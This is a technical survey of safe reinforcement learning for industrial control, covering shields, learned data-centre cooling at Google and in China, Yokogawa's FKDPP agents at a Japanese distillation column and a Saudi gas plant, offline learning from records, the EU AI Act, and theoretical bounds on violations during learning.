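A shield guarantees safety only if the plant behaves in ways the shield's model allows. Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield by solving a game, in which they count any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller because the shield only has to work in plants that fit the model.

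In the chemical plant, a small error in the assumed flow rates could let a tank run empty even if every agent obeyed its shield. Three inflows deliver at least 6.45 litres per second to unit 9, and the consumer draws at most 6.3. If a partly blocked pipe reduced the minimum flow from 2.15 to 2.09 litres per second at all three inflows, they might deliver only 6.27, and the tank could slowly empty during a long peak in demand. Building the shield for a wider range of flows may not solve this, because with a minimum of 2.09 there might be no shield for this tank.

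*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes shields that limit the probability of a violation but do not rule it out. The method uses data to estimate a range that very likely contains the true probability of each outcome of each action, then computes a shield for the worst case within those ranges.

Suppose a valve sticks in 2 of 100 trials, and the safety rule allows at most a 5% chance of sticking. A shield that uses the single best estimate, 2%, would let the agent use the valve. But at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 7%, so a robust shield, which uses this upper limit, would forbid it. If the valve stuck in 20 of 1,000 trials, the upper limit would be 3.1%, and the robust shield would allow it too.

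In experiments with small or moderate amounts of data, shields based on single estimates often missed the required level of safety. The robust shields met it, but at first the agents using them earned less reward. With too little data, the estimated ranges were so wide that no shield could meet the requirement.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues collected between 10 and 20,000 samples of every action in every state. Since that includes dangerous actions, most of the data for a real plant would have to come from a simulator or past operation. They tested a single agent in small worlds such as a version of Pac-Man, and left the extension to games with several players for future work.

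### The effort of building a model

Pranger and Könighofer argue that practical obstacles have kept shields out of most reinforcement learning research. An engineer has to write the model in a specialised language, decide which details matter for safety, and connect the shield to the learning software. Their Python library, TempestPy, automates the last step. Before training, it calculates the risk of every action in every state. This risk is the probability of an eventual safety violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield blocks actions whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold.

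In one of the library's grid-world tests, a robot crossed slippery tiles next to lava, with thresholds of 1% and 0.1%. The shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and had few accidents, while the unshielded agent kept having accidents even after learning the task reasonably well.

The threshold applies to each decision separately, so the risks can add up. An agent that takes an independent 1% risk 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one accident. The robust shields avoid this by tracking how much of the total permitted risk remains. A plant that makes a decision every half second would need to do the same or use a threshold very close to zero.

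The library can also generate models automatically, but only for its own grid worlds. For a chemical plant, engineers would still have to write the model, including the limits on every flow. The tools list every state individually, which restricts them to small models. This is less of a problem if each shield can cover a small part of the system, such as a single tank in the chemical plant.

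## Learning on the live cooling system of Google's data centres

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), by Lazic, Lu and colleagues, describes a learning controller that tried random settings on working equipment in one of Google's data centres. The chemical plant with precomputed shields exists only in simulation.

The controller ran the many dozens of air handlers on a large server floor. An air handler blows hot air from the servers over coils of chilled water and returns it to the cold aisles between the server racks. Each handler has two settings, fan speed and water valve opening. The controller had to keep the temperatures in the cold aisles, and the pressure difference between cold and hot aisles, close to their targets while using little power and water.

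### Three hours of random settings

The controller started with a model that predicted no change whatever it did. To learn the real effects, it moved every fan and valve at random, in steps of 30 seconds:

$$u_{t+1} = \max\big(u_{\min},\; \min(u_{\max},\; u_t + v_t)\big), \qquad v_t \text{ uniform between } -\Delta \text{ and } \Delta$$

Here $u_t$ is one setting at step $t$. The range from $u_{\min}$ to $u_{\max}$ came from past operation, and $\Delta$ limited the change per step, since large changes can wear out the hardware. If $\Delta$ were 2 percentage points of fan speed, a fan's speed would typically drift by about 22 points over the 360 steps in three hours, provided it did not reach either end of its range. That drift is enough to show the fan's effect on temperature without any sudden change.

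Limiting each setting to a range does not rule out harmful combinations of settings. Before the experiment, each handler had its own PID controller, a fixed feedback rule. Lazic and colleagues note that these independent controllers could settle into a state where some handlers did little while others ran at full capacity to compensate. A range based on such records might include low settings that were harmless only because neighbouring handlers were compensating. If six neighbouring handlers each spend half their time in the lower half of their range, independently of one another, all six will be in the lower half at once in one step in 64, or almost three minutes in three hours.

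Lazic and colleagues call the exploration safe and plot the temperatures of an example run, but they do not count violations. A reviewer for NIPS, the conference that published the study, asked whether they had also monitored temperatures at critical points. The paper's account of exploration mentions only the limits on the settings.

### From a simple model to a controller

The controller fitted a linear model to the data:

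$$x_t = \sum_{k=1}^{5} A_k x_{t-k} + \sum_{k=1}^{5} B_k u_{t-k} + C\,d_{t-1}$$

The vector $x$ contains the temperatures and pressures, $u$ the fan and valve settings, and $d$ the conditions the controller cannot change, such as the heat from the servers. The controller learns the matrices $A_k$, $B_k$ and $C$. Each temperature or pressure depends only on nearby equipment, and similar locations share parameters, so three hours of data were enough to learn them.

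The controller used model-predictive control. Every 30 seconds, it took new measurements, searched for the sequence of settings with the lowest predicted penalty, and carried out only the first step. The penalty was the sum of squared deviations from the targets and the squared use of fans and water. The limits on range and rate of change still applied, but the temperature was only a target, and being half a degree too warm added the same penalty as being half a degree too cold.

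The table compares a day of this controller with a week of the existing PID controllers, using the same type of temperature target. The costs are in arbitrary units:

| Chilled water | Server load | PID controllers | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20.5 °C | Up to 70% | 95.3 | 106.4 |
| Above 20.5 °C | Up to 70% | 107.9 | 104.9 |
| Up to 20.5 °C | Above 70% | 170.3 | 130.5 |
| Above 20.5 °C | Above 70% | 187.8 | 128.7 |
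| All conditions | All loads | 142.2 | 116.7 |

The controller cut costs by about 6%, or 9% when it regulated the cold aisles directly. The comparison leaves out the quarter of the data in which temperature or pressure was furthest from its target. That is reasonable for comparing costs, but those periods matter most for safety.

Exploration also produced better training data than normal operation. Lazic and colleagues trained a second model on a week of PID records, 56 times as much data as the exploration produced, and a third on three hours in which the controller always chose the best action according to its current model. After adjustment for operating conditions, the average cost was 110 for the model trained on exploration data, 118 for the one trained on PID records and 140 for the third. Each model controlled the floor for only about a day, and the first two had almost the same cost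 before the adjustment, though the first stayed closer to its targets.

### Widening the range safely

Without past records, an engineer can start with a narrow range and widen it. *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues, 2017) gives a method for this, motivated by the same cooling problem. The method starts from one action known to be safe, such as setting the fans and water flow very high. It then allows other actions only if they keep temperatures within limits under every model that is still plausible given the data.

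Suppose full cooling keeps an aisle at 22 °C, the limit is 27 °C, and each point of reduced cooling raises the temperature by 0.3 °C, give or take 0.2 °C. In the worst case, each point adds 0.5 °C, so the controller may reduce cooling by 10 points. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, four times as much data halves it to 0.1 °C. The worst case is then 0.4 °C per point, and the controller may reduce cooling by 12.5 points.

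Lu and colleagues tested the method only on a stylised model of a data centre. The method's guarantee holds with high probability for one run of limited length, so the risk adds up if the controller explores repeatedly.

### Direct control with eight safeguards

A separate Google project worked on the plant that supplies the chilled water. In 2016, Google announced that machine learning from its DeepMind laboratory had cut cooling energy by up to 40%. That system only recommended actions, and operators found that carrying them out took too much effort. In August 2018, Gamble and Gao's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* announced a successor that controls the equipment directly.

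Every five minutes, the system takes readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature, and the system discards any action whose predicted effects are too uncertain. It checks the best remaining action against the operators' list of safety constraints and sends it to the data centre, where the local control system checks it again against its own limits.

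Other safeguards apply after an action has passed both checks. The system monitors the constraints continuously, stays in constant contact with the equipment, and gradually switches to a neutral state if it violates a constraint. It can also hand control to conventional rules, and operators can override it at any time.

The developers also kept the system within a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some savings for safety. Over nine months, its savings in energy per unit of cooling grew from 12% to about 30%. Gamble and Gao attribute this to more data. They describe the operation as safe but do not report how often the system broke a constraint or handed over control.

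They also do not say whether the system explored deliberately. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as confirmed reinforcement learning. The clearest public evidence comes from a later paper by researchers at DeepMind, Google and the building-technology company Trane, who describe their reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to the data-centre one.

### Trials in two commercial buildings

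*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports live trials at a university and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. In each, one agent controlled the chiller plant, which cools the water for the whole site. The agent and Trane's rule-based controller alternated daily for three months. After adjusting for weather and demand, Luo and colleagues found energy savings of about 9% at one site and 13% at the other.

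The agent first learned from records of the existing controller. During the trials it retrained daily on all the data so far, so it was learning while it ran the plant. Every five minutes it considered up to 100,000 combinations of settings. A group of neural networks predicted the effects of each, and the spread $\sigma$ of their predictions around the mean $\mu$ measured the uncertainty. The agent kept an action only if

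$$\mu_c + \alpha\,\sigma_c \le u$$

for every limited quantity $c$ with limit $u$, where $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution. With $\alpha = 1$ and a limit of 7.5 °C on the water temperature, a prediction of 7.0 ± 0.2 passes, but one of 6.8 ± 1.0 fails.

Among the remaining actions, the agent usually chose one with low predicted energy use and low uncertainty. Occasionally it explored, and uncertainty then counted in an action's favour. Suppose one action is predicted to use 500 ± 10 kW and another 510 ± 40 kW. The agent normally compares the pessimistic values, 510 and 550, and picks the first. When exploring, it compares the optimistic values, 490 and 470, and favours the second. Exploration therefore risked using more energy but, if the agent's predictions were right, did not risk breaching the limits. If no actions remained, control went back to the existing rules.

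The agent had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the sensor readings that followed. It could guarantee only the action constraints, because meeting the sensor constraints depended on predictions. It met the sensor constraints most of the time, at a rate comparable to the existing controller's. Luo and colleagues also found the constraints hard to write down. Facility managers could recognise a bad situation but had never had to list all such situations in advance. Some constraints conflicted and left the agent with no permitted action, and others forbade actions that the existing controller took routinely.

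The data caused further trouble:

- The existing controller rarely varied its settings, so the first models learned to ignore the agent's actions altogether. Luo and colleagues wrote tests based on engineering knowledge to detect this, and eventually trained only on the agent's own data, although they had about ten times as much from the old controller.
- A day of operation gave only about 300 examples, yet managers expected the agent to match the old controller within weeks.
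- Sensors drifted and chillers became dirty, so the effects of an action changed over time.
- Changing the number of running chillers had consequences for two hours, while most other effects appeared within 15 minutes. Luo and colleagues left that decision to fixed rules.

### Using physics to predict unsafe temperatures

A model trained on data from safe operation has little information about unsafe states. *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) uses the laws of heat to supply that information. The method, developed at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, first trains the agent to imitate the existing controller. The agent then learns by trial and error, while a safety layer corrects any action predicted to overheat the hall.

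In its simplest form, the prediction is a heat balance:

$$T = T_{\text{in}} + \frac{P}{c f}$$

where $T$ is the hall temperature, $T_{\text{in}}$ the temperature of the supplied air, $P$ the heat from the servers, $f$ the airflow and $c$ a constant that can be fitted to records of safe operation. Suppose the servers give off 100 kW, the supplied air is at 18 °C and $c$ is 1 kJ per kilogram and degree. An airflow of 10 kg/s keeps the hall at 28 °C. At 6 kg/s it would reach 34.7 °C, above the limit of 32 °C, and the formula predicts this even if the fans have never run so slowly. A straight line fitted near 10 kg/s would predict exactly 32 °C and let the action through.

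Wang and colleagues tested the method only in simulation. The table shows violations during the first 50 days of learning, with a decision every 15 minutes. Wang and colleagues report the count for the last method and its ratios to the others, so the other counts are approximations calculated from those ratios. A quarter of each method's violations exceeded the limit by more than the amount in the last column.

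| Protection during learning | Violations | Excess temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | about 500 | 14.5 °C |
| Full cooling after each violation | about 360 | 7.6 °C |
| Safety layer with a linear model | about 500 | 2.3 °C |
| Simple heat balance | about 450 | 1.5 °C |
| Heat balance that follows the temperature over time | 5 | 0.8 °C |

The last version also cut the data centre's total power use by 26% in a tropical climate, compared with the simulator's built-in controller. The simple heat balance did much worse because it assumes that the hall reaches a steady temperature within each 15-minute period. Wang and colleagues doubt that any such method can rule out violations completely, and suggest keeping a standby cooling unit as a final safeguard.

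### Reports since 2024

Learned cooling control is now in regular use. *The intelligent loop* (Talib, 2025) lists Google and Meta among its users, along with pilots at Microsoft and a reinforcement learning system at Singapore's National Supercomputing Centre that cut costs by 11% to 15%. It reports savings of up to 30% for Google, the same level that was announced in 2018. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization* (2025) reports that another system, which learned from recorded logs, ran for 2,000 hours in a production data centre without violations.

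Independent evidence is still limited. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployments lags behind the development of algorithms.

Some developers have also become more cautious than Google was in 2018. *LC-Opt* (2025), a simulator for liquid-cooled supercomputers, treats developing a policy on live hardware as too risky. Its deployment plan is to train the agent in simulation, then run it in "shadow mode", in which operators log its decisions without carrying them out. The agent controls a non-critical part of the system, under supervision, only after these steps. Shadow mode is safe, but it cannot show how the agent's actions would have affected the cooling system.

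### What would carry over to a grid

Google's safeguards depend on having time to intervene. Cold-aisle temperatures respond slowly to fans and valves, so a monitor can detect a bad trend and switch to full cooling, which is expensive but usually safe. Power grids can fail faster. The Iberian blackout spread in 24 seconds, less than one time step of the server-floor controller, and an operator cannot undo a line trip simply by restoring the previous settings. Even data centres may now have less time to respond, since Talib reports that large AI computing clusters cause frequent, unpredictable swings in heat.

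The approach therefore suits slow tasks best, such as scheduling batteries or heating. It could also work for inverters on a feeder that starts well within its voltage limits, with droop control as the fallback. It is poorly suited to switching lines on a transmission grid, where a rate limit is meaningless and the fallback may come too late.

### If several agents explored at once

These live systems are largely single-agent. On Google's server floor, dozens of air handlers explored at once, but one controller chose all the settings and received all the results. It could separate the effect of each fan because it had the settings of the others. If each handler had its own agent, the other handlers' trials would be unexplained noise in that agent's data. For example, if six handlers affected a temperature equally and explored independently, five-sixths of the variation they caused would come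 from handlers that any one agent didn't control.

Rate limits would also have to account for the number of agents. Suppose each inverter on the toy feeder may change its setting by 0.05 per step, and the voltage is 1.045 p.u. Two inverters can raise the voltage by at most 0.0015 per step, so it stays within the voltage limit for at least three steps, which gives a monitor time to react. Ten inverters with the same individual effect can raise it by 0.0075 per step, enough to exceed the limit in the first step.

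Uncertainty estimates would also become less reliable. The agent in the commercial buildings judged an action by how well its networks agreed about past data. If neighbouring agents retrained overnight, those networks might still agree on predictions that were no longer accurate.

The agents could take turns exploring, but 50 air handlers at three hours each would need more than six days. Handlers far apart could explore at the same time, because each mainly affects its own part of the floor. Inverters on the same feeder are less able to do this, because each changes the voltage at many buses.

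Separate agents may still control individual areas better. When Wang and colleagues had one agent run two halls with different target temperatures, both halls fluctuated more than a single hall did. They suggest giving each hall its own agent and applying the correction in each hall separately, but they did not test this. If the halls share a chiller, the corrections could interfere, because the two agents might together demand more cooling than it can supply.

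## Gas and chemical plants whose agents learn before they take control

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, trains its agents by trial and error in a simulator, and engineers test them before they control any real valves. The remaining risk comes from differences between the simulator and the plant.

### A distillation column in Japan

The best-documented example is a column at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials, which separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Steam and waste heat from other processes heat the column, and Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* explains that the supply of waste heat varies. Conventional controllers could not keep the liquid level steady while making full use of the waste heat. So operators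 adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a report sponsored by Yokogawa.

The project began in August 2020. Engineers built a simulator from the plant's design data and trained the agent in it. Yokogawa (2022) describes the checks that followed. The engineers compared the agent's choices with past records, including periods when something had gone wrong. They then gave the agent live measurements and asked experienced operators whether they agreed with its instructions. For six months, operators reviewed the agent's proposals and entered the ones they accepted by hand.

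The agent controlled the valves directly for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Fixed rules limited its settings. The plant's alarms and interlocks, which automatically block unsafe operations, stayed active, and operators could switch the agent off at any time. They never had to take over, and all the product met its specification. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a staff member recalls several phone calls from nervous operators asking whether they could stop the agent, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

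The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and Yokogawa (2023) announced the agent's formal adoption in March 2023. By then the agent had operated through outdoor temperature variations of about 40 °C and used 40% less steam than manual control, counting the steam needed to maintain the liquid level. In 2026, an ENEOS manager said the system had run for more than four years without problems caused by the model.

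In November 2026, Yokogawa (2026) began selling a version of its CENTUM control system with built-in AI functions. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) reports that the learned model now runs in the same controller as the plant's ordinary control loops. Previously, it ran on a separate station connected to the control system (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, *Smart control, real impact*, 2025).

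Donepudi and colleagues also call the algorithm "constantly learning", but in the process they describe, the agent learns in a simulator before installation. At Yokkaichi, too, learning took place between versions of the model. Yokogawa's accounts differ on how often a new version was needed. In its 2023 announcement, the company says that the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown, but in the later case study it says that a new, more stable version started in April 2022. In either case, the agent that ran the column followed a fixed policy, responding to new measurements without trying out actions in order to learn.

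### How FKDPP learns

Yokogawa developed the algorithm, factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP), with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018. In an interview for *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (Purdum, 2025), a Yokogawa consultant traced it to a method for training robots with many moving parts. That method, kernel dynamic policy programming, dates from a 2017 paper cited in *Cautious Policy Programming* (2021).

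Dynamic policy programming limits how much the policy changes at each update. In its basic form, the new probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\pi_{k+1}(a\,|\,s) \;\propto\; \pi_k(a\,|\,s)\; e^{\,\eta\, Q_k(s,a)}$$

where $Q_k$ is the estimated future reward and $\eta$ sets the size of the change. Suppose an agent is equally likely to open or close a valve, and one noisy trial makes opening look better by 1. With $\eta = 0.5$, the probability of opening rises to 62%. A rule that always chose the best-looking action would jump to 100%. If the next trial points equally strongly the other way, the probability returns to 50%, so a single misleading result does little harm.

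The kernel measures how similar two states are. The agent estimates the value of a new state mainly from similar states it has already encountered, which lets it learn from few examples. But it has little data for estimating the value of a state unlike any in its training.

"Factorial" means that the algorithm splits up the joint action. Four valves with five positions each have 625 combinations, but the algorithm has to evaluate only 20 individual positions. The saving is greatest when the valves have largely separate effects. When they interact, as the two inverters on the toy feeder do, the best position of one valve depends on the others.

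Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*, tested a related algorithm on a commercial simulator of an entire chemical plant. Without a model of the process, it learned a stable policy that performed comparably to an advanced model-based controller. Kanokogi, one of FKDPP's inventors, says that FKDPP needed only about 30 trials (presumably whole simulated runs) in an earlier simulation with four valves and nine sensors. Many other algorithms need thousands of trials.

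So few trials make it conceivable to learn on real equipment. Kanokogi reports that FKDPP once learned to run the heating and ventilation of a Yokogawa semiconductor plant in about 20 iterations, on a day when production was stopped. Such stoppages are rare for a distillation column in continuous operation.

FKDPP learns about operating limits through penalties in its reward, as the consultant told Purdum. The penalties make the agent less likely to approach a limit but cannot prevent it from doing so, so the column at Yokkaichi also has fixed limits on the agent's settings.

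### Several agents at a gas plant

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several FKDPP agents were controlling the acid gas removal unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. In this unit, a liquid called an amine solution absorbs carbon dioxide and poisonous hydrogen sulphide from raw natural gas. Steam then heats the solution to drive these gases out, so that the plant can reuse the solution.

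Yokogawa first built a simulator of the plant and trained the agents in it. Engineers evaluated how reliable and valid the agents' control was, then connected them to the plant's CENTUM system so that its existing safety functions would still apply. They introduced the agents in three phases, each covering more of the unit, until the agents controlled the core process.

The companies report that the plant uses 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, and that the process is more stable and needs far less manual intervention. These were initial results, and a detailed evaluation was still under way. The announcement gives no figures for limit violations or for how often the safety functions intervened.

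Two agents' savings can be unsafe in combination even if each is safe by itself, as with the two inverters on the toy feeder. If one agent cuts the flow of amine while another cuts the steam that regenerates it, the treated gas may contain too much hydrogen sulphide.

Yokogawa describes the agents as coordinated, while its consultant told Purdum that they worked independently. Both could be true if the agents learned together in the simulator and now act separately. In that case, they could have learned to avoid harmful combinations that occur in the simulator, but they could not agree on a response to an unfamiliar one. The phased introduction helps because engineers can observe each new part of the system alongside the parts already running.

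### Learning from records alone

Some plants are too complex to simulate accurately. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) argue in *DeepThermal* that coal-fired power stations are among them, where extreme heat and pressure leave parts of the process without sensors. Such plants have years of operating records, and offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on those records alone.

The main difficulty is that the agent overvalues actions that the records do not contain. In many algorithms, a critic learns to predict future reward from the target

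$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

The maximum picks the action with the highest estimate, even if that estimate is a guess. Suppose the records of a cooling system contain fan speeds around 70%, and the critic correctly values 70% at 11. The critic has also learned that slower fans save energy, so it values 30% at 13. At 30%, the hall would overheat, and the true value is 2. An agent learning by trial would choose 30%, observe the result and correct the estimate, but an offline agent can't do this because it learns only from the records.

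The error can also compound, as in the cost critic of the multiplier method. If every target is too high by 0.5 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the overestimate can grow to 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50.

DeepThermal uses the records to train a neural network that simulates the boiler, then limits how far the agent can trust it. If a small change to the inputs alters a prediction a lot, the method discards that prediction. It also reduces the simulated reward for combinations of state and action that are rare in the records:

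$$\hat{r} \;\leftarrow\; \frac{\hat{r}}{1 + \kappa\,\max(0,\; l - p)}$$

Here $p$ measures how common the combination is, $l$ is a threshold and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\kappa = 5$, a combination that scores 0.2 below the threshold gets half the predicted reward, while one at or above the threshold gets all of it. A multiplier handles the safety limits, as in the methods for solar inverters, but it responds to costs predicted from recorded and simulated data, so it requires no new violations on the real boiler.

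Four Chinese power stations installed the system, which displayed recommended settings for operators to apply by hand. In six published tests at two of the stations, most lasting between one and one and a half hours, the maximum gains in combustion efficiency ranged from 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points. A gain of half a point would save a 600-megawatt unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. But the tests compared efficiency before and after the change, without a parallel control, so some of the improvement may have had other causes.

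### From advice to control of a server room

A later system from the same research group controls equipment directly. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained one policy for each of two server rooms in a commercial Chinese data centre, using 15 to 20 months of records. The policy sets the fan speed and water valve of up to 11 cooling units. In simplified form, training maximises

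$$\lambda\, Q(s, \pi(s)) \;-\; \|\pi(s) - a\|^2 \;-\; \ell(s, \pi(s))$$

where $a$ is the action in the records and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the estimated reward. The second term penalises departures from the recorded action. On a scale from 0 to 1, moving a fan from 70% to 30% costs 0.4² = 0.16. If $\lambda = 0.25$, an overestimate that makes 30% look better by 0.5 adds only 0.125, so the policy stays at 70%. An apparent advantage of 2, as in the earlier example, adds 0.5 and outweighs the penalty.

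The third term offers some protection against such errors. One network predicts how an action changes the state, and another works backwards from the predicted state. If the first predicts that the action raises a reading by 0.4, but the second lowers it by only 0.1 when working backwards, the two disagree and the policy is penalised for choosing that action. In the published system, this comparison uses the networks' internal representation of the state.

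The data centre's operator first let the policy control only 4 cooling units per room, then 6 and finally all of them. During the 2,000 hours of operation, no cold aisle exceeded its limit of 25 °C. Cooling used 14% to 21% less energy per unit of server energy than under the existing PID controllers. To avoid abrupt changes, the equipment received the average of the policy's last five decisions, made at five-minute intervals. This averaging also slows the response to a sudden fault, since raising the fan speed from 60% to 80% took 20 minutes.

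Zhan, Zhu and colleagues compared their method with others in a small test room with 22 servers because they could not risk a violation in a production data centre. CQL, a standard offline algorithm that lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the recorded data, still broke the test room's temperature limit. Penalising such actions does not guarantee safety, even if it makes the learned values more realistic.

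### The first days on the real plant

Simulators and records both often leave out rare events. A fault that happens once every five years on average has only about a one in three chance of appearing in two years of records, and a simulator contains only the faults its builders included. An agent can also learn to exploit a simulator's mistakes, because training favours actions that earn high rewards, including those whose effects the simulator predicts too optimistically.

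The first days of live operation are therefore arguably still exploration. Even if the policy is fixed, some of its actions have effects that nobody has yet observed. Engineers at Yokkaichi used data on the agent's behaviour from this period to improve the next version.

Developers reduce the risk by handing over control in stages. Shadow mode, described earlier for liquid-cooled supercomputers, can reveal obvious mistakes before the agent acts. The six months of manual entry at Yokkaichi also let operators see how the column responded to the proposals they accepted. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, that period would have covered about 17,500 decisions. But operators are most likely to reject unusual proposals, so the actions with the least-known effects may reach the plant only after the handover. That could explain why the operators were still surprised during the 35-day test.

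Giving the agent only part of the equipment limits the damage it can do, but the rest of the equipment can hide the agent's errors. Suppose each of 11 cooling units should provide 10 kW of cooling, and the learned policy provides 10% too little. When the policy controls four units, they fall 4 kW short, and the other seven can compensate by providing about 6% more cooling each. Once the policy controls all 11, the shortfall is 11 kW and no PID-controlled unit is left to compensate. Engineers should therefore also check whether the remaining units are providing more cooling than before.

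Longer operation provides stronger evidence. If violations occur independently, 2,000 hours without one are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about one a month. Four years without one would lower that limit to about one every 16 months. The calculation assumes that conditions stay the same, so earlier hours count for less after a new version of the policy or a major change to the plant.

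Interlocks remain necessary because no trial period is long enough to include every fault. They work whatever the agent does, but protect only against hazards that engineers anticipated. Interlocks, like a fallback to full cooling in a data centre, suit slow processes better than a power grid, where disconnecting equipment can make a failure worse.

### Systems that keep learning under the EU AI Act

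The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. Under the Act, such a component directly protects infrastructure or people but is not necessary for the infrastructure to function. A learned filter that blocks dangerous switching on a grid would probably qualify, while an agent that only saves steam might not if separate interlocks provide the protection. Providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after deployment must reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs distort the data for later learning. Substantial changes to a system require a new conformity assessment unless the provider specified and documented them in advance. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products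 covered by existing EU safety laws, such as machinery.

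## How safety during learning affects its speed

A safeguard can change how many steps the agents need to reach a given performance, how many violations they cause on the way, and how well the finished controller performs. Improving one can worsen another. In the household battery test of CommonPower, for example, training without a safeguard produced the best learned controllers but caused frequent violations. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) prioritizes safety, tolerating poor performance during learning but requiring the limits to hold in every episode.

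### Why a safeguard can slow learning or speed it up

A safeguard slows learning if it keeps agents from seeing the results of informative actions. A safety layer replaces many different unsafe proposals with the same safe action, so agents cannot tell those proposals apart by their results. Rewarding agents for needing less correction helps them do so.

A safeguard can also prevent an agent from learning a better policy. Suppose the best arrangement of a substation takes two switching operations, and the intermediate arrangement loads a line to 102% for one time step. Grid2Op allows such a brief overload, but a filter that rejects any action loading a line above 98% would block the first operation, so the agent would never discover the better arrangement. The idle rule may have had a similar effect on the transmission-grid agents.

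A safeguard speeds up learning if it prevents early failures. Suppose each random action has a 1% chance of causing a blackout that ends the episode. The agent then reaches step 1,000 in only 1 episode in 23,000, so it learns almost nothing about that stage of the episode. If a filter cuts the risk to 0.1%, the agent reaches step 1,000 in 37% of episodes.

Removing useless actions also speeds up learning, though the gain depends on how many there are. In the standard theory, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of actions. Ruling out the 7 of a substation's 63 arrangements that disconnect a generator or load would therefore reduce the samples needed by about 11%. A risk model that keeps 512 of 66,978 actions could reduce them far more, if the good actions are among those kept. Shielded agents also learned faster in the hot-water tank.

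### What "zero violation" means in the theory

The theory mostly covers small systems with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps. It measures learning speed by regret, the total reward lost during learning compared with the best policy $\pi^*$ that respects the limit:

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_R(\pi^*) - J_R(\pi_k)\big)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the policy in episode $k$, and $J_R$ is its expected reward per episode. In good algorithms, regret grows as $\sqrt{K}$. The average loss per episode then shrinks as $1/\sqrt{K}$, so halving it takes four times as many episodes.

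In earlier algorithms, the total violation also grew with $\sqrt{K}$. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves that the total violation can stay at zero, with high probability, if the agent starts with a known policy whose expected cost $c_0$ is strictly below the limit $d$. If the agent knows $c_0$ but not the policy itself, the paper's second algorithm keeps the total violation below a constant, however long training lasts. But safe episodes can cancel unsafe ones in that total, and the violations occur in the first episodes.

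An agent without a safe policy has to choose its first actions blindly, and any of them may be harmful. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, therefore consider a known safe policy necessary. It also has to leave some room below the limit, because exploration uses up that room. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, use a rule that shows how. At the start of each episode, the agent chooses at random between the known policy and a new one, and runs the new one with probability

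$$\frac{d - c_0}{w - c_0}$$

where $w$ is the highest expected cost that the new policy could have, given the data so far. If $w$ is within the limit, the agent always runs the new policy.

Suppose an episode is one day on a feeder, the cost is the number of steps with a voltage violation, and the limit is 3. The known policy averages 1 violation a day, and the new one might average as many as 21. The agent may then try the new policy on 2/20, or 10%, of days. If the known policy averaged 2.8 violations, the agent could try the new one on only about one day in 91.

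"Zero violation" in these proofs means that the expected cost, calculated before the random choice, never exceeds the limit, so the feeder may still have 21 violations on a day when the agent tries the new policy. This guarantee is the weakest of those described at the beginning, applied to every episode of learning instead of only to the final policy. For limits that apply at every step, Zuo and Stradi have a separate result in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026). There, the agent has to learn which actions are unsafe, and the bound on the total violation still grows with $\sqrt{K}$, or more slowly if safe and unsafe actions are easy to tell apart.

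### How a small margin slows learning

The zero-violation algorithm of Liu, Zhou and colleagues runs only the known policy until its data confirm that this policy is safely below the limit. Confirming a margin half as large takes four times as long. For margins below 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, this opening phase lasts at most

$$\frac{H^4 S^3 A}{(d-c_0)^2}$$

episodes. For a tiny system with 10 states, 3 actions, 10 steps per episode and a margin of 0.5, that is 120 million. The formula is a worst-case bound, so it shows how the time grows and does not predict how long learning will take.

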